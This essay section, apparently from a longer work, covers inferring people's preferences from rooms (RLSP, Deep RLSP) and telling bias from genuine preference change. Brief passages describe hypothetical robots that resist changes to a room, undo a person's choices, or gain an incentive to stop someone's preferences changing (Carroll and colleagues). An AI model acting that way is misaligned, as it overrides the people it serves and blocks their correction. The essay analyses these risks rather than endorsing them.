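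RLSP needs an accurate model of the room's dynamics, meaning how the room changes by itself and in response to actions. Otherwise it could not infer which parts of the room Alice was responsible for. If the model predicted that broken vases mend themselves overnight, for example, an intact vase would be much weaker evidence that she had taken care.

The method also needs sensible features, which Shah and colleagues chose by hand. If any scoring of states were allowed, a reward function that gave 1 to the room exactly as it stands and 0 to every other arrangement would explain the room very well, but a robot with that reward function would try to stop anyone from moving a chair. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same trick when they built a reward function out of a person's behaviour.

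Jeon and colleagues fit this evidence into their general formula by treating the state of the room as an option that Alice picked from all the possible states. They average the reward over the histories leading to each state before applying the exponential, so the number of histories doesn't affect the state's probability. If Alice is indifferent to the vase and crosses the room once, the formula gives a probability of 1/2 that the vase stays intact, even though two of the three routes spare it. The probability would still be 1/2 if 99 out of 100 routes spared it, so an intact vase in a quiet corner would wrongly count as evidence that Alice cared about it. RLSP avoids this error by summing over histories.

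### Five simulated rooms

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in five small grid rooms. In nearly every test, the robot's instructions left out something Alice cared about. The robot maximised the reward inferred from the room plus λ times the reward in its instructions. The researchers tuned λ and the equivalent settings for the other methods. This tuning is much easier in a simulation than in a real house, where the true reward is unknown.

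They compared RLSP with three alternatives. The first followed the instructions alone. The second added a penalty for any change in the room's features. The third, relative reachability, penalised the robot for making other states harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing.

| Room | Instructions alone | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | RLSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
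| Vase on the robot's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train that breaks if stepped on | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no instructions | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, mentioned in the instructions | Succeeds | Only if the penalty is small | Only if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
| Train that needs batteries, not mentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
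| Vase that Alice never passed | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

In the train room, the robot that was penalized for any change immediately broke the train, because a broken train stays in one place. RLSP gave the train's position no weight, since the position didn't help explain the state of the room.

The apple and battery rooms show why inferring preferences can be better than discouraging change. Alice's basket had been empty and now held two apples, so RLSP inferred that she wanted apples in the basket and picked more. In the battery room, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running. RLSP inferred that she wanted a running train, and also that she didn't want batteries, because putting a battery in the train would satisfy either preference. The second inference did no harm here, but in a real house it could lead a robot to throw out the spare batteries for the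 smoke alarm.

RLSP failed with the distant vase for the same reason that a vase in the corner gives weak evidence. Alice had no reason to go near it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences, and the robot walked into it. Shah and colleagues point out that RLSP would also fail to infer that people prefer an atmosphere with oxygen, because human action isn't what keeps the oxygen there.

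When the algorithm was no longer given Alice's starting point and treated every starting point as equally likely, the robot avoided the distant vase, because some of those starting points would have taken her past it. This improved the robot's behavior but not really its inference, which treated the intact vase as evidence of Alice's preferences even though she had never had the chance to break it.

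RLSP also has to assume how long Alice has been acting in the room. If the assumed time is too short, Alice could have had almost any goal, so RLSP learns little. It still infers correctly what to avoid when the assumed time is too long, but with too much confidence. In the vase illustration, mistaking ten crossings for a hundred would raise the odds from 45 to 1 to more than 10¹⁶ to 1, which is far too high but still supports the right conclusion.

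Overestimating how long Alice has been acting causes more problems when the robot has to infer a task. If she picked only two apples in a hundred steps, she would seem to hardly care about apples, since she could have picked many more. In the battery room, the only history that fits a hundred steps is one where she waited until the 98th to put the battery in, and no reward function explains that well. At worst, the robot did about as well as it would have by following its instructions alone.

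### From squares to simulated bodies

Adding up every possible past is feasible only in very small worlds. Lindner and Shah describe a version called Deep RLSP that samples likely pasts instead. One learned model estimates which action led to the present state, and another estimates what the state was before that action. By alternating between them, the algorithm can reconstruct a past of any length. It also learns the features, using a neural network that compresses each state into a shorter list of numbers.

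The gradient is an approximate version of the earlier one, and Deep RLSP computes it in three steps:

1. Simulate backwards from the observed state to find out what probably happened.
2. Simulate forwards to find out what someone with the current weights would do.
3. Raise the weights of features that appear in the backward runs, and lower the weights of features that appear in the forward runs.

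When the two sets of runs match, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

Lindner and Shah tested this in a physics simulator with a running "cheetah" and a one-legged "hopper". They trained each one to move forward, then gave Deep RLSP only a single state from the result. Deep RLSP learned to move both forward, though less well than a system trained on the true reward. It also learned from a single state to balance the cheetah on its front leg, but only roughly, and the head sometimes touched the ground. Lindner and Shah judged the balancing by watching videos because nobody had a reward function for it. By comparison, an earlier method needed a person to compare 750 pairs of video clips to teach the cheetah to run.

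Learning this much from one state is impressive, but the test was quite different from inferring preferences from a lived-in room. The states included the speed of each joint, so they showed movement as well as position. Each state also came from the middle of the behaviour that the algorithm had to learn, which makes it more like a frame from a demonstration than the result of years of tidying. The human and the robot had the same simulated body. Lindner and Shah think the method is promising for learning constraints such as not breaking vases, but their experiments focused on imitation.

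Some later work on household robots uses the arrangement of objects in a home without reconstructing how it came about. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025) describes a robot that decides where to put new objects by looking at where things already are, and sometimes at earlier observations of the same home. This is harder when people are happy to keep an object in any of several places. It also means that finding a mug on a different shelf may not show that anyone's preferences have changed.

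*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) divides people's reasons for putting an object somewhere into four types: it fits well there, it is easy to reach because they use it often, it belongs with related objects, or most people would expect to find it there. When a planner used participants' own preferences, expressed in terms of these reasons, its arrangements closely resembled theirs. Separating the reasons could help an observer interpret a change. If Alice moves her blender to the back of a cupboard, she may still want frequently used things within reach but be using the blender less.

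### When Alice stops caring

RLSP assumes that Alice had the same weights throughout the past it reconstructs. Suppose instead that her attitude to the vase could have changed halfway through the ten crossings. The illustration then has four cases:

| Alice's attitude to the vase | Chance it is intact after ten crossings |
|---|---|
| She always cared | 0.782 |
| She cared for five crossings, then stopped | 0.116 |
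| She was indifferent for five crossings, then started to care | 0.116 |
| She never cared | 0.017 |

An intact vase is 45 times as likely if the person always cared about it as if they never cared, but only 6.7 times as likely as if they stopped caring. It is equally likely whether they stopped or started caring, because both cases multiply the same ten probabilities in a different order. A robot therefore can't tell these two cases apart from the intact vase, though it needs to know which is true to decide whether to protect the vase.

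A robot that began with even odds and assumed fixed preferences would be 98 per cent sure that Alice cares about the vase today. If it instead considered all four cases equally likely beforehand, it would be 87 per cent sure. It would be just as sure after only five crossings, because when her earlier attitude doesn't predict her present one, only the last five count. A more recent change is even harder to detect. If she stopped caring just before the tenth crossing, the intact vase would favour "always cared" over "stopped caring" by only 1.5 to 1, and if she stopped this morning, it would favour neither.

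Dated photographs would help in some cases. A picture of the vase taken after the fifth crossing adds no information if the vase is intact now, because it must have been intact then too. But if the picture shows an intact vase and the vase is now broken, the evidence favours "stopped caring" by 7.5 to 1 over "always cared", and by 6.7 to 1 over "never cared". The vase could still have been broken through a lapse in a hurried week, so the robot would have to distinguish a lapse from a change in preference, as Alice's assistant must with her dinner.

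A state that builds up gradually mixes the effects of a person's earlier and later preferences. If Alice picked ten apples in her first month and then lost interest, the basket after two months would look the same as if she had picked five a month. An observer who assumed fixed preferences would infer a moderate interest in apples that she never had, much as pooling the tea drinker's two months suggested indifference. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about reward functions learned from feedback. When a person gives feedback at different times and in different frames of mind, the learned function blends conflicting evaluations and may not match anything the person would want at any one time.

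### Dust, moving boxes and an old treadmill

Two of Rohin Shah's examples show how a state can mislead an observer even if the person's preferences stay the same. In the first, a robot can tell clean vases from dusty ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. When it finds a dusty vase, it assumes somebody must have made it dusty, and infers that Alice wanted it that way. The robot mistakes an effect of the environment's dynamics for evidence of Alice's preferences.

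In the second, the robot arrives the day before Alice moves house and infers that she likes having a lot of boxes in her living space, when she only wants them for moving her things. RLSP makes this error because its mathematics treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plan, and so treats whatever the robot finds as the result she was aiming for. A model in which she keeps acting after the robot arrives could allow for her using the boxes later.

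People also leave old arrangements in place after their preferences have changed, because changing them takes effort. Suppose Alice bought a treadmill when she was keen on exercise and has since lost interest. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that getting rid of it would be worth 1 unit to her but would take 3 units of effort. With β at 1, she leaves it where it is on any given weekend with probability 0.88, so there is a 28 per cent chance that it will still be there after ten weekends. An observer who ignored the effort would put that chance at about two in a million, and would be nearly certain that she liked having the treadmill if it was still there.

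Alice's kitchen could mislead her assistant in the same way. If she filled it with steamers and wholegrain flour while she was on her diet and now cares more about enjoying her meals, the kitchen will still look like it belongs to someone who wants to eat healthily. The assistant might take this as independent confirmation of her old instruction, even though both reflect the preferences she had then.

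Some traces do show roughly when someone last did something. A robot that knows how quickly dust settles could tell from the dust on the treadmill that nobody has used it for months. Sour milk, a wilted plant or a calendar left on March could also help. These clues narrow down when a change could have happened, but they don't show whether the person wanted to stop.

A robot that acted on an outdated inference could also make that inference harder for Alice to correct. Shah and colleagues note that RLSP will very probably infer a reward function that scores the room highest exactly as the robot found it. If Alice then moved the treadmill to the garage, a robot that never updated its estimate would have a reason to bring it back.

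A more capable robot might even try to stop her preferences from changing. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a person cares about the score and delivering plates, but would start to care about onions too after delivering an onion. A robot that maximises the person's initial preferences has an incentive to block the person from putting an onion in the pot, even when the onion would raise the score. RLSP's robot would not plan this, because it has no model of changing preferences. Giving it such a model while keeping the old objective would create the incentive.

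Bias is a problem here as well. Suppose Alice leaves the washing-up until morning every night, although she hates waking up to it. RLSP models her as noisily rational, so it would treat the dirty dishes as evidence that she doesn't mind them. An observer who saw her get angry about the dishes each morning might suspect present bias, but would have no reason to suspect it from the dishes alone.

### How people read physical traces

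People make inferences like these without much effort. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people pictures of simple rooms with up to three doors, three possible goals and a small pile of cookie crumbs. The participants judged which door someone had come in by and which goal they had been heading for. The researchers compared their answers with a model very similar to RLSP:

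p(scene | door, goal) = Σ p(scene | path) · p(path | door, goal), summed over the possible paths

In the model, people take efficient paths and are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any step. If a five-step path and a ten-step path both pass through the spot where the crumbs lie, a person on the shorter path would be twice as likely to drop them there as a person on the longer one.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the average judgements, compared with 0.49 for a simpler method based on features such as how far the crumbs were from each goal. When another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken, the doors and goals in their drawings had a correlation of 0.89 with the first group's judgements. This is good evidence that people reconstruct what happened rather than just picking the nearest goal. As with the judges of the donut walks, however, the participants'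 agreement with the model doesn't show that their judgements were correct. They also knew from the instructions that somebody had been there and had gone straight to one of the three goals, which helped them a good deal.

In another experiment, 160 participants also saw which doors or goals the same person had chosen on nine earlier visits. Participants combined this history with the crumbs roughly as the model did (correlation 0.91). But the pictures showed only how many times the person had made each choice, not in what order. Six visits to one goal followed by three to another would have looked the same as those nine visits in a mixed order, so participants could not have noticed a change of preference.

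The last experiment is closer to the problem of earlier and later selves. Forty people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one person or two had been in the room. The correlation between their judgments and the model's fell to 0.76, with a wide plausible range of 0.43 to 0.91 because there were only 15 scenes. People differed most from the model when the evidence favored one answer but wasn't conclusive. Lopez-Brau and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to weigh one-person explanations against two-person ones. Deciding whether one lasting preference or two successive ones shaped a home requires a similar comparison, usually with much messier evidence.

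People do seem to have the knowledge of dynamics that RLSP needs. The review *Traces of Our Past* (Jara-Ettinger and Schachner, 2024) reports that people tend to see order as a sign that someone created it, but this tendency can disappear or even reverse when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Someone who reasons like this would not blame Alice for the dust. *What happened here?*, a study of how children infer actions from indirect evidence, reports that they can also learn from an absence of traces, as with the intact vase. Lifting an upside-down cup full of rice usually leaves grains behind, while lifting one that holds a few large rocks may leave nothing, so a clean table is evidence against the first action but not the second.

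A still scene can sometimes show that a person's state of mind changed. Jara-Ettinger and Schachner describe research in which children looked at a dresser with some drawers open and others closed. From the pattern, the children could judge whether someone had known where to look, or had searched for a while and then suddenly remembered. They could tell because searching and remembering leave different drawers open. But a dusty treadmill can look the same whether its owner lost interest in exercise or gave it up reluctantly. A visitor could guess that Alice had stopped using hers, but would probably have to ask whether she had wanted to stop.

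## Using the person's own verdict as the test

On this test, a shift in someone's behaviour is a bias if the person, on reflection, would disown it. To apply it to Alice, an observer would ask her whether she had wanted to give up exercise. Much of the test's appeal is that an observer who defers to her needs no theory of what is good for her.

"On reflection" means that the person knows the relevant facts, is calm enough to think and has noticed the shift. Disowning a shift means thinking it was wrong, not just disliking how it turned out. Someone who carries an umbrella all through a dry day may be annoyed without thinking the choice was wrong. A shift the person would endorse isn't a bias, but it may come from new information or circumstances rather than a change in what they want.

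Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer needs some normative assumption. This criterion assumes that people's considered opinions of their own behaviour are correct. It fails if the person has no such opinion and would not form one, if reflection would reach different opinions depending on where it started, if the earlier and later selves would disagree, or if the observer cannot find out what the opinion is, any of which can happen.

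### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt provided the terms for this test in a 1971 essay on free will. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about another desire, such as the wish not to crave cigarettes. A second-order volition is the wish for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

Frankfurt compares three addicts. The unwilling addict wants not to act on the craving. The willing addict is glad of the craving and would try to restore it if it faded. The wanton has no view about which desire to act on. Under the criterion, the unwilling addict's drug-taking is a bias and the willing addict's is a preference, even if they take the same dose. The wanton's drug-taking is neither, because the wanton has no verdict on the craving.

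Few adults are entirely wanton, but *Frankfurt's Theory*, a summary of the essay, applies the idea to single actions. People act wantonly when the desire that moves them does not result from a second-order volition. Much everyday behaviour is probably wanton in this sense. The tea drinker who drifted to coffee, for example, may never have asked themselves which drink they wanted to want.

Second-order desires can also conflict. In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters describes Sharon, who is addicted to marijuana. She partly wants to keep wanting it and partly wants to be rid of the desire, and she enters a rehabilitation programme. Peeters counts her wish to be rid of the desire as her second-order volition because it is the one that takes effect. But by that criterion, if she relapsed, her wish to keep the desire would count instead, and we would again be inferring what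 Sharon wants from what she does.

A third-order desire could settle the conflict, but it could conflict with other third-order desires. Frankfurt later suggested that the series of higher-order desires can stop when a person is satisfied with a desire and has no urge to change it. *Freedom as Satisfaction* (2004) objects that we also need to know how the person came to be satisfied, since satisfaction that merely happens to someone is not a sign of freedom.

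### Blocking an influence on oneself

Armstrong makes a similar proposal for AI systems in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, using the buyer whose bids drift towards a random number. Suppose the buyer plans tomorrow's bids today without accounting for the number, because they don't realise it will affect them. Their picture of themselves is wrong as a prediction, but Armstrong suggests it could still describe their values correctly. If it does, the number's effect is a bias.

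This is weak evidence, because people leave things out of their plans for many reasons. Someone who books a week in the mountains may not foresee that they will fall in love with climbing, but that doesn't make their love of climbing an error.

Armstrong's second version is more convincing. In it, the buyer can stop their future self from seeing the number, and does so whenever they are aware of its effect but not otherwise. A buyer who enjoyed naming nearby numbers would have no obvious reason to do this. The buyer seems to be opposing the number's influence, so we can classify that influence as a bias with some confidence.

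Blocking is still behaviour, so it supports this conclusion only if we assume that people block what they don't value. They often do, but demand for commitment can have other causes, and people sometimes block influences they would later be grateful for. A student from a strict sect might refuse to read outsiders' books for fear of being persuaded. By Armstrong's test, any doubts that outsiders still managed to raise would be a bias.

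### Asking people which choice was the mistake

Economists have tried putting the question to people directly. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, in three stages:

1. Participants saw rules of choice drawn with coloured circles. For each, they decided whether the rule should make a later choice on their behalf or whether they would rather make it themselves.
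2. They answered 33 questions about lotteries, which the researchers had picked to catch people breaking the rules.
3. Whenever someone had accepted a rule and broken it, they saw the rule and their clashing choices side by side. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything alone.

One rule is that someone who picks an option from a set of three should also pick it when only one of the others is available. Suppose black offers a 20 per cent chance of $10, grey a 40 per cent chance of $6, and white a 20 per cent chance of $7. Someone might pick black from all three, then pick grey when white is missing. White is just a worse version of black, so its presence is no good reason to switch between black and grey, but it may make black look more attractive.

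Some participants might have accepted any rule the researchers showed them. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Participants accepted the standard rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposites about 10 per cent of the time. But accepting a rule didn't help them follow it. They broke the rules they had accepted in 30 per cent of cases and the rules they had declined in 24 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

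| Response to a clash | Standard rules (468 clashes) | Opposite rules (124 clashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the lottery choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the clash as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret the 47 per cent as mistakes by the participants' own standards. That is reasonable, since participants knew more when they revised than when they first chose, and the instructions didn't favour either kind of revision. But in over a third of the clashes, people kept both the rule and the choices that conflicted with it, so they gave no verdict on which was wrong. Some may have been tired. Participants left 31 per cent of clashes unresolved at their first chance to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could also be due to chance.

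People who changed their lottery choices showed that they thought the choices were inconsistent, but they could usually fix this in two ways. The person in the example could choose black both times or grey both times, and either fix counts the same in the results. An assistant would need to know which fix the person preferred, and whether they had a reason for it or just wanted to get past the screen.

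The rule most relevant to changes of mind over time is what Nielsen and Rehbeck call consistency, which requires the same choice whenever the same two options come up. When people broke it, they changed their lottery choices to fit it 79 per cent of the time and never simply dropped the rule. But the session lasted about an hour, leaving little time for preferences to change. Someone who answered the same question differently ten years later might well reject the rule.

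### When the verdict depends on the question

People's verdicts were less stable in later studies. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated part of their experiment online with 500 people, using one of the harder rules, independence. Under this rule, mixing the same third lottery into two others should not change which of the two you prefer. When people had broken the rule, they changed their choices to fit it 31 per cent of the time, and they did the same for the opposite rule just as often. At least some of them were probably complying with whatever rule they were shown.

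Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People were clearly more willing to correct their choices for a rule than for its opposite in only two of the six cases. These were the rule about adding a third option and transitivity, which forbids circular preferences. For the other four rules, the difference was too small or too uncertain to count, though in some cases very few people had accepted the opposite rule, so a real difference would have been hard to detect.

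Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about a third option on 451 new participants online. On average, people corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. The difference is real but smaller than in the original laboratory study, where the figures were about 71 and 17 per cent. Bayle and colleagues suggest that some rules are too complicated for people to recognise when they have broken them. If so, someone who declines to correct a choice may not be endorsing it.

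The question can also leave out a person's reasons. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, displayed lotteries in a way that made it easier to see why someone might want to break a rule. For example:

| Chance of this column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

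Both lotteries give a 20 per cent chance of €30, but Lottery 1 gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38 per cent. A standard rule therefore requires choosing Lottery 1. Yet someone who chose it could end up in the last column with nothing, knowing that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret has a reason to choose Lottery 2.

Herweg and colleagues left out the opposite rules, whose presence might have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also let people revise all their choices about a rule together, whether or not they had accepted or broken it. They called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Among the 237 participants, 240 pairs of a person and a rule fitted one of these definitions, of which about 70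 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes.

The two teams counted different people, which explains part of the gap. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at choices that broke rules people had accepted at the start, while Herweg and colleagues included people who had never wanted the rule. The experiments suggest that people who accept a simple rule often want to correct a choice that breaks it, but that an observer should not assume that everyone accepts the rule.

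### Whether reflection has a single end

The statistician Leonard Savage once changed his mind in the way the criterion requires. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell the case. Savage preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which his own theory of rational choice did not allow. He then imagined that a draw from 100 tickets would decide each prize:

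| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 make no difference to either choice, because they pay the same in Gambles 1 and 2 and the same in Gambles 3 and 4. On the remaining tickets, both choices are between a certain $500,000 and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the certain prize, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

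Infante and colleagues accept that he was free to reason this way, but see no reason to think that his reflections led to the one correct answer. He could also have removed the conflict by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Someone who began with Gambles 3 and 4 might notice that an 11 per cent chance is hardly better than a 10 per cent chance, while the larger prize is five times the size. They might then decide that they had been wrong to choose the certainty of Gamble 1. Both people would have reflected carefully, but they would reject different choices as mistakes.

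Reflection may also never produce a stable verdict. A commenter on *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* imagines a philosopher who uses heroin and keeps changing their mind about whether it gives them what they really want. Their view changes through introspection, argument and even brain scans, while the experience of the drug stays the same.

In some cases, the starting point hardly matters. Infante and colleagues give the example of people who buy electricity or gas on a needlessly expensive tariff because the prices are hard to compare. Nearly all of them would rather pay less for the same energy, and would say so whichever tariff they looked at first. But Alice has no common measure, like price, for choosing between health and enjoyment.

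### When earlier and later selves disagree

In Derek Parfit's example of the Russian nobleman, best known from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the same man gives two clear verdicts that contradict each other. A young socialist will inherit large estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as no longer him.

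Suppose he does change and asks her to revoke it. The young man would disown the change as a corruption, while the older man endorses it and may think he has outgrown a naive enthusiasm. Whether the change counts as a bias depends on which of them we ask, and adding "on reflection" to the test doesn't settle that choice.

Armstrong's blocking test seems to favour the young man, because he took steps against the influence of age and wealth. But if the older man hired a lawyer to get round the document, he would be taking steps against the influence of his younger self. The younger self acted first only because he existed first. Alice likewise tried to block her later self when she told the assistant to refuse fast food, and her earlier self when she told it to disregard that instruction.

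People may be bad at foreseeing how they will change, which is one reason to favour later selves. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or tastes had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people tended to report more change than slightly younger people predicted. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform today.

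The people looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked this for personality against a survey that had measured the same Americans about ten years apart, and concluded that the predictions were the main source of the gap. But their measure of change ignored its direction, which creates two problems. Someone who expects to change, without knowing in which direction, may sensibly give their present score as their best guess, which then counts as predicting no change. Noise in the ratings also counts as change. With the rating noise from the poster example, two separate ratings will differ by 0.89 points on average even if the person stays the same.

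If there is an illusion, it weakens advance verdicts like "I would never want that", because the speaker has hardly considered that they might come to want it. It doesn't weaken the nobleman's verdict, because he correctly predicts his change and condemns it anyway.

### Choices made under suspect conditions

Some economists try to avoid hypothetical reflection by using only people's actual choices. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) count a person as better off with x than with y, roughly speaking, if the person never chooses y when x is available. This standard never overrules a choice, but it often gives no ranking. If Alice picks the salad a week ahead and the burger at the table, the standard ranks neither above the other.

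To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel let an observer discard choices made under suspect conditions. As Infante and colleagues explain, these are conditions that impair a person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out what they intend. The remaining choices serve as the person's verdict. If Alice's burger orders all came at the end of double shifts, when she was too tired to read the menu, the observer could discard them and conclude that she is better off with the salad.

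Deciding what counts as impairment is difficult. In the Amsterdam snack experiment, hunger drew people's attention to filling food. An observer could discard the choices people made while hungry, because hunger distorts attention, and conclude that they prefer fruit. But people who have just eaten may be unable to imagine being hungry, and discarding their choices instead would suggest a preference for chocolate. A genuine change of preference causes a different problem. If Alice used to choose salads and now chooses burgers, both with a clear head, neither set of choices is suspect. An observer who pooled them would get no ranking of the two foods, although Alice had a definite preference at every point.

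### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object more generally to "preference purification", their term for removing errors from people's choices to find out what they "really" want. They argue that this method assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Inattention, weak will and poor arithmetic belong to the shell, and the agent inside is supposed to have complete and consistent preferences, but psychologists have found no such agent.

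"Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent" gives the example of Joe, who chooses cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. It compares him with an imagined SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited information, intelligence and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts don't determine which is worth more to him, he would make no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, just as Joe does. We could insist that a rational person must rank the two, but SuperReasoner might then have to invent a ranking, and we would have no grounds for saying Joe had it all along.

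The same problem arises in a well-known experiment on prices. Students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Having just been given a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as much. But that judgment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

One reply, from Bernheim's *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, is that the approach he developed with Rangel respects choices directly and needs no unverifiable assumptions about a person's underlying aims. This is a fair answer for the basic standard, which can leave the cake and the fruit unranked. It is less convincing once an observer discards choices, because calling a condition an impairment requires some idea of what the person was trying to do.

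The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose defence of purification was one of Infante and colleagues' main targets, also replied. In *On the Econ within* (2016), they acknowledge that he does not fully endorse the approach they had criticised. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how well someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An observer can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that a flawless reasoner inside the person already holds them. But coherence alone doesn't determine how much the mug is worth to a student, because one who valued it at $7.12 in both situations would be as coherent as one who valued it at $3.12 in both.

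The objection is strongest when an observer relies on what someone *would* say under ideal conditions that never arise. If the person has actually disowned the behaviour, the observer doesn't need to assume a hidden agent. Infante and colleagues also offer a more modest option for professionals who must decide on someone's behalf, which is to tidy inconsistent preferences into a usable form without claiming to have discovered what the person truly wanted.

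### The smoker and the convert

The criterion works well for a smoker who wants to quit. She says so when she is calm, not only after a coughing fit. She has thrown away her lighters and asked her friends not to offer her cigarettes. She would have said the same before she started smoking, and she expects to be glad once she has stopped. She would call the smoking a bias whether we asked her before she started, now, or after she quit. An assistant that helps her resist a craving would be acting on her wishes, though it would still have to learn how much discomfort she is willing to accept.

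The person's own verdict is less helpful with Bob, the smoker who is in denial about the risks. He does not currently disown his smoking. The verdict that matters is the one he would give if he accepted the evidence, and an observer can only guess at that until he does.

A religious convert who approves of his conversion is an even harder case. He gives away a tenth of his income, endorses doing so, and is grateful for whatever changed him. Five years ago, he would have been appalled. More reflection may not resolve this, because the conversion also changed the standards he would use to judge it. If his present approval were enough, any change that also made the person approve of it would pass the test, including one produced by manipulation.

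We could instead treat approval as evidence, but not proof, that the change involved no error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 98 per cent of converts approve of their conversion if it involved no error and 90 per cent approve if it did. A convert's approval then favours "no error" by only 1.09 to 1. Disapproval is much more informative for changes like this one, because few people disown a change that has also reshaped their standards. In this example, it would favour "error" by 5 to 1.

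Alice's assistant could therefore learn something by asking her about the burger the next morning. If she regularly regrets it by then and her only reason for eating it was a craving, she resembles the smoker. If she is still as happy with it as she was at dinner, she resembles the convert, and only her old instruction counts against the change.

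## Judging a change by how it came about

The convert's approval is weak evidence because the conversion may have produced it, so an observer might instead ask how the change happened. On this criterion, the observer should discount a change in preferences if a defective process caused it, whatever the person now thinks of it. A love of jazz that grew from going to concerts would count as the person's own, but one instilled by a cult would not.

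### The fox and the grapes

Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, illustrates a defective process with the fable of a hungry fox who finds that he can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted in this way to what is available. The fox also makes a factual mistake, since the grapes aren't sour. Richard Holton points out in a preface to the book that the fox might instead have simply stopped wanting them. He would then believe nothing false, so correcting his beliefs would not bring the old preference back.

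Elster wanted to show a problem with the utilitarian view that we should satisfy people's preferences. If the fox no longer wants the grapes, keeping them from him doesn't make him worse off by his own ranking, but he has that ranking only because he couldn't have them. If people adapted completely to whatever they got, every policy would satisfy them equally, so their preferences couldn't help us choose one.

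Elster contrasts the fox with someone who plans their own character, such as a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want only what they can have. The Stoic and the fox both end up not wanting the grapes, but the Stoic acts on a preference about their own preferences, whereas a blind drive changes the fox's preferences "behind his back".

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two cases differ but finds Elster's account of the difference unclear. The defect can't just be that the fox's change was unconscious, because people get hungry and sleepy without deciding to. Having a preference about one's preferences doesn't guarantee a sound process either. In an example Colburn borrows from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a woman brought up to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes and wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her upbringing gave her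 that wish, so acting on it would hardly make her more independent.

Colburn's own answer is that the fox's preference has a covert cause, a cause that can explain the preference only while the person is unaware of it. Suppose a cinema flashes adverts for ice cream between the frames of a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. The audience want ice cream at the interval and assume that they just like it. If they learned about the adverts, they might find their own reasons for wanting ice cream, or they might start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the adverts alone would no longer explain a preference they sincerely held. Similarly, the fox couldn't keep calling the grapes sour if he knew he did so only because they were out of reach. The Stoic's change of preference has no covert cause, because the Stoic knows why they stopped wanting the grapes and is content with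 the reason.

Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument does not show that anything is wrong with preferences formed covertly. The reply has some force, because a hidden cause can give someone a preference that suits them. A person who took up swimming because of a hidden advert might be healthier and happier for it. Still, because the advert was hidden, there is reason to tell them about it and see whether they want to keep swimming.

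### When adjusting is sensible

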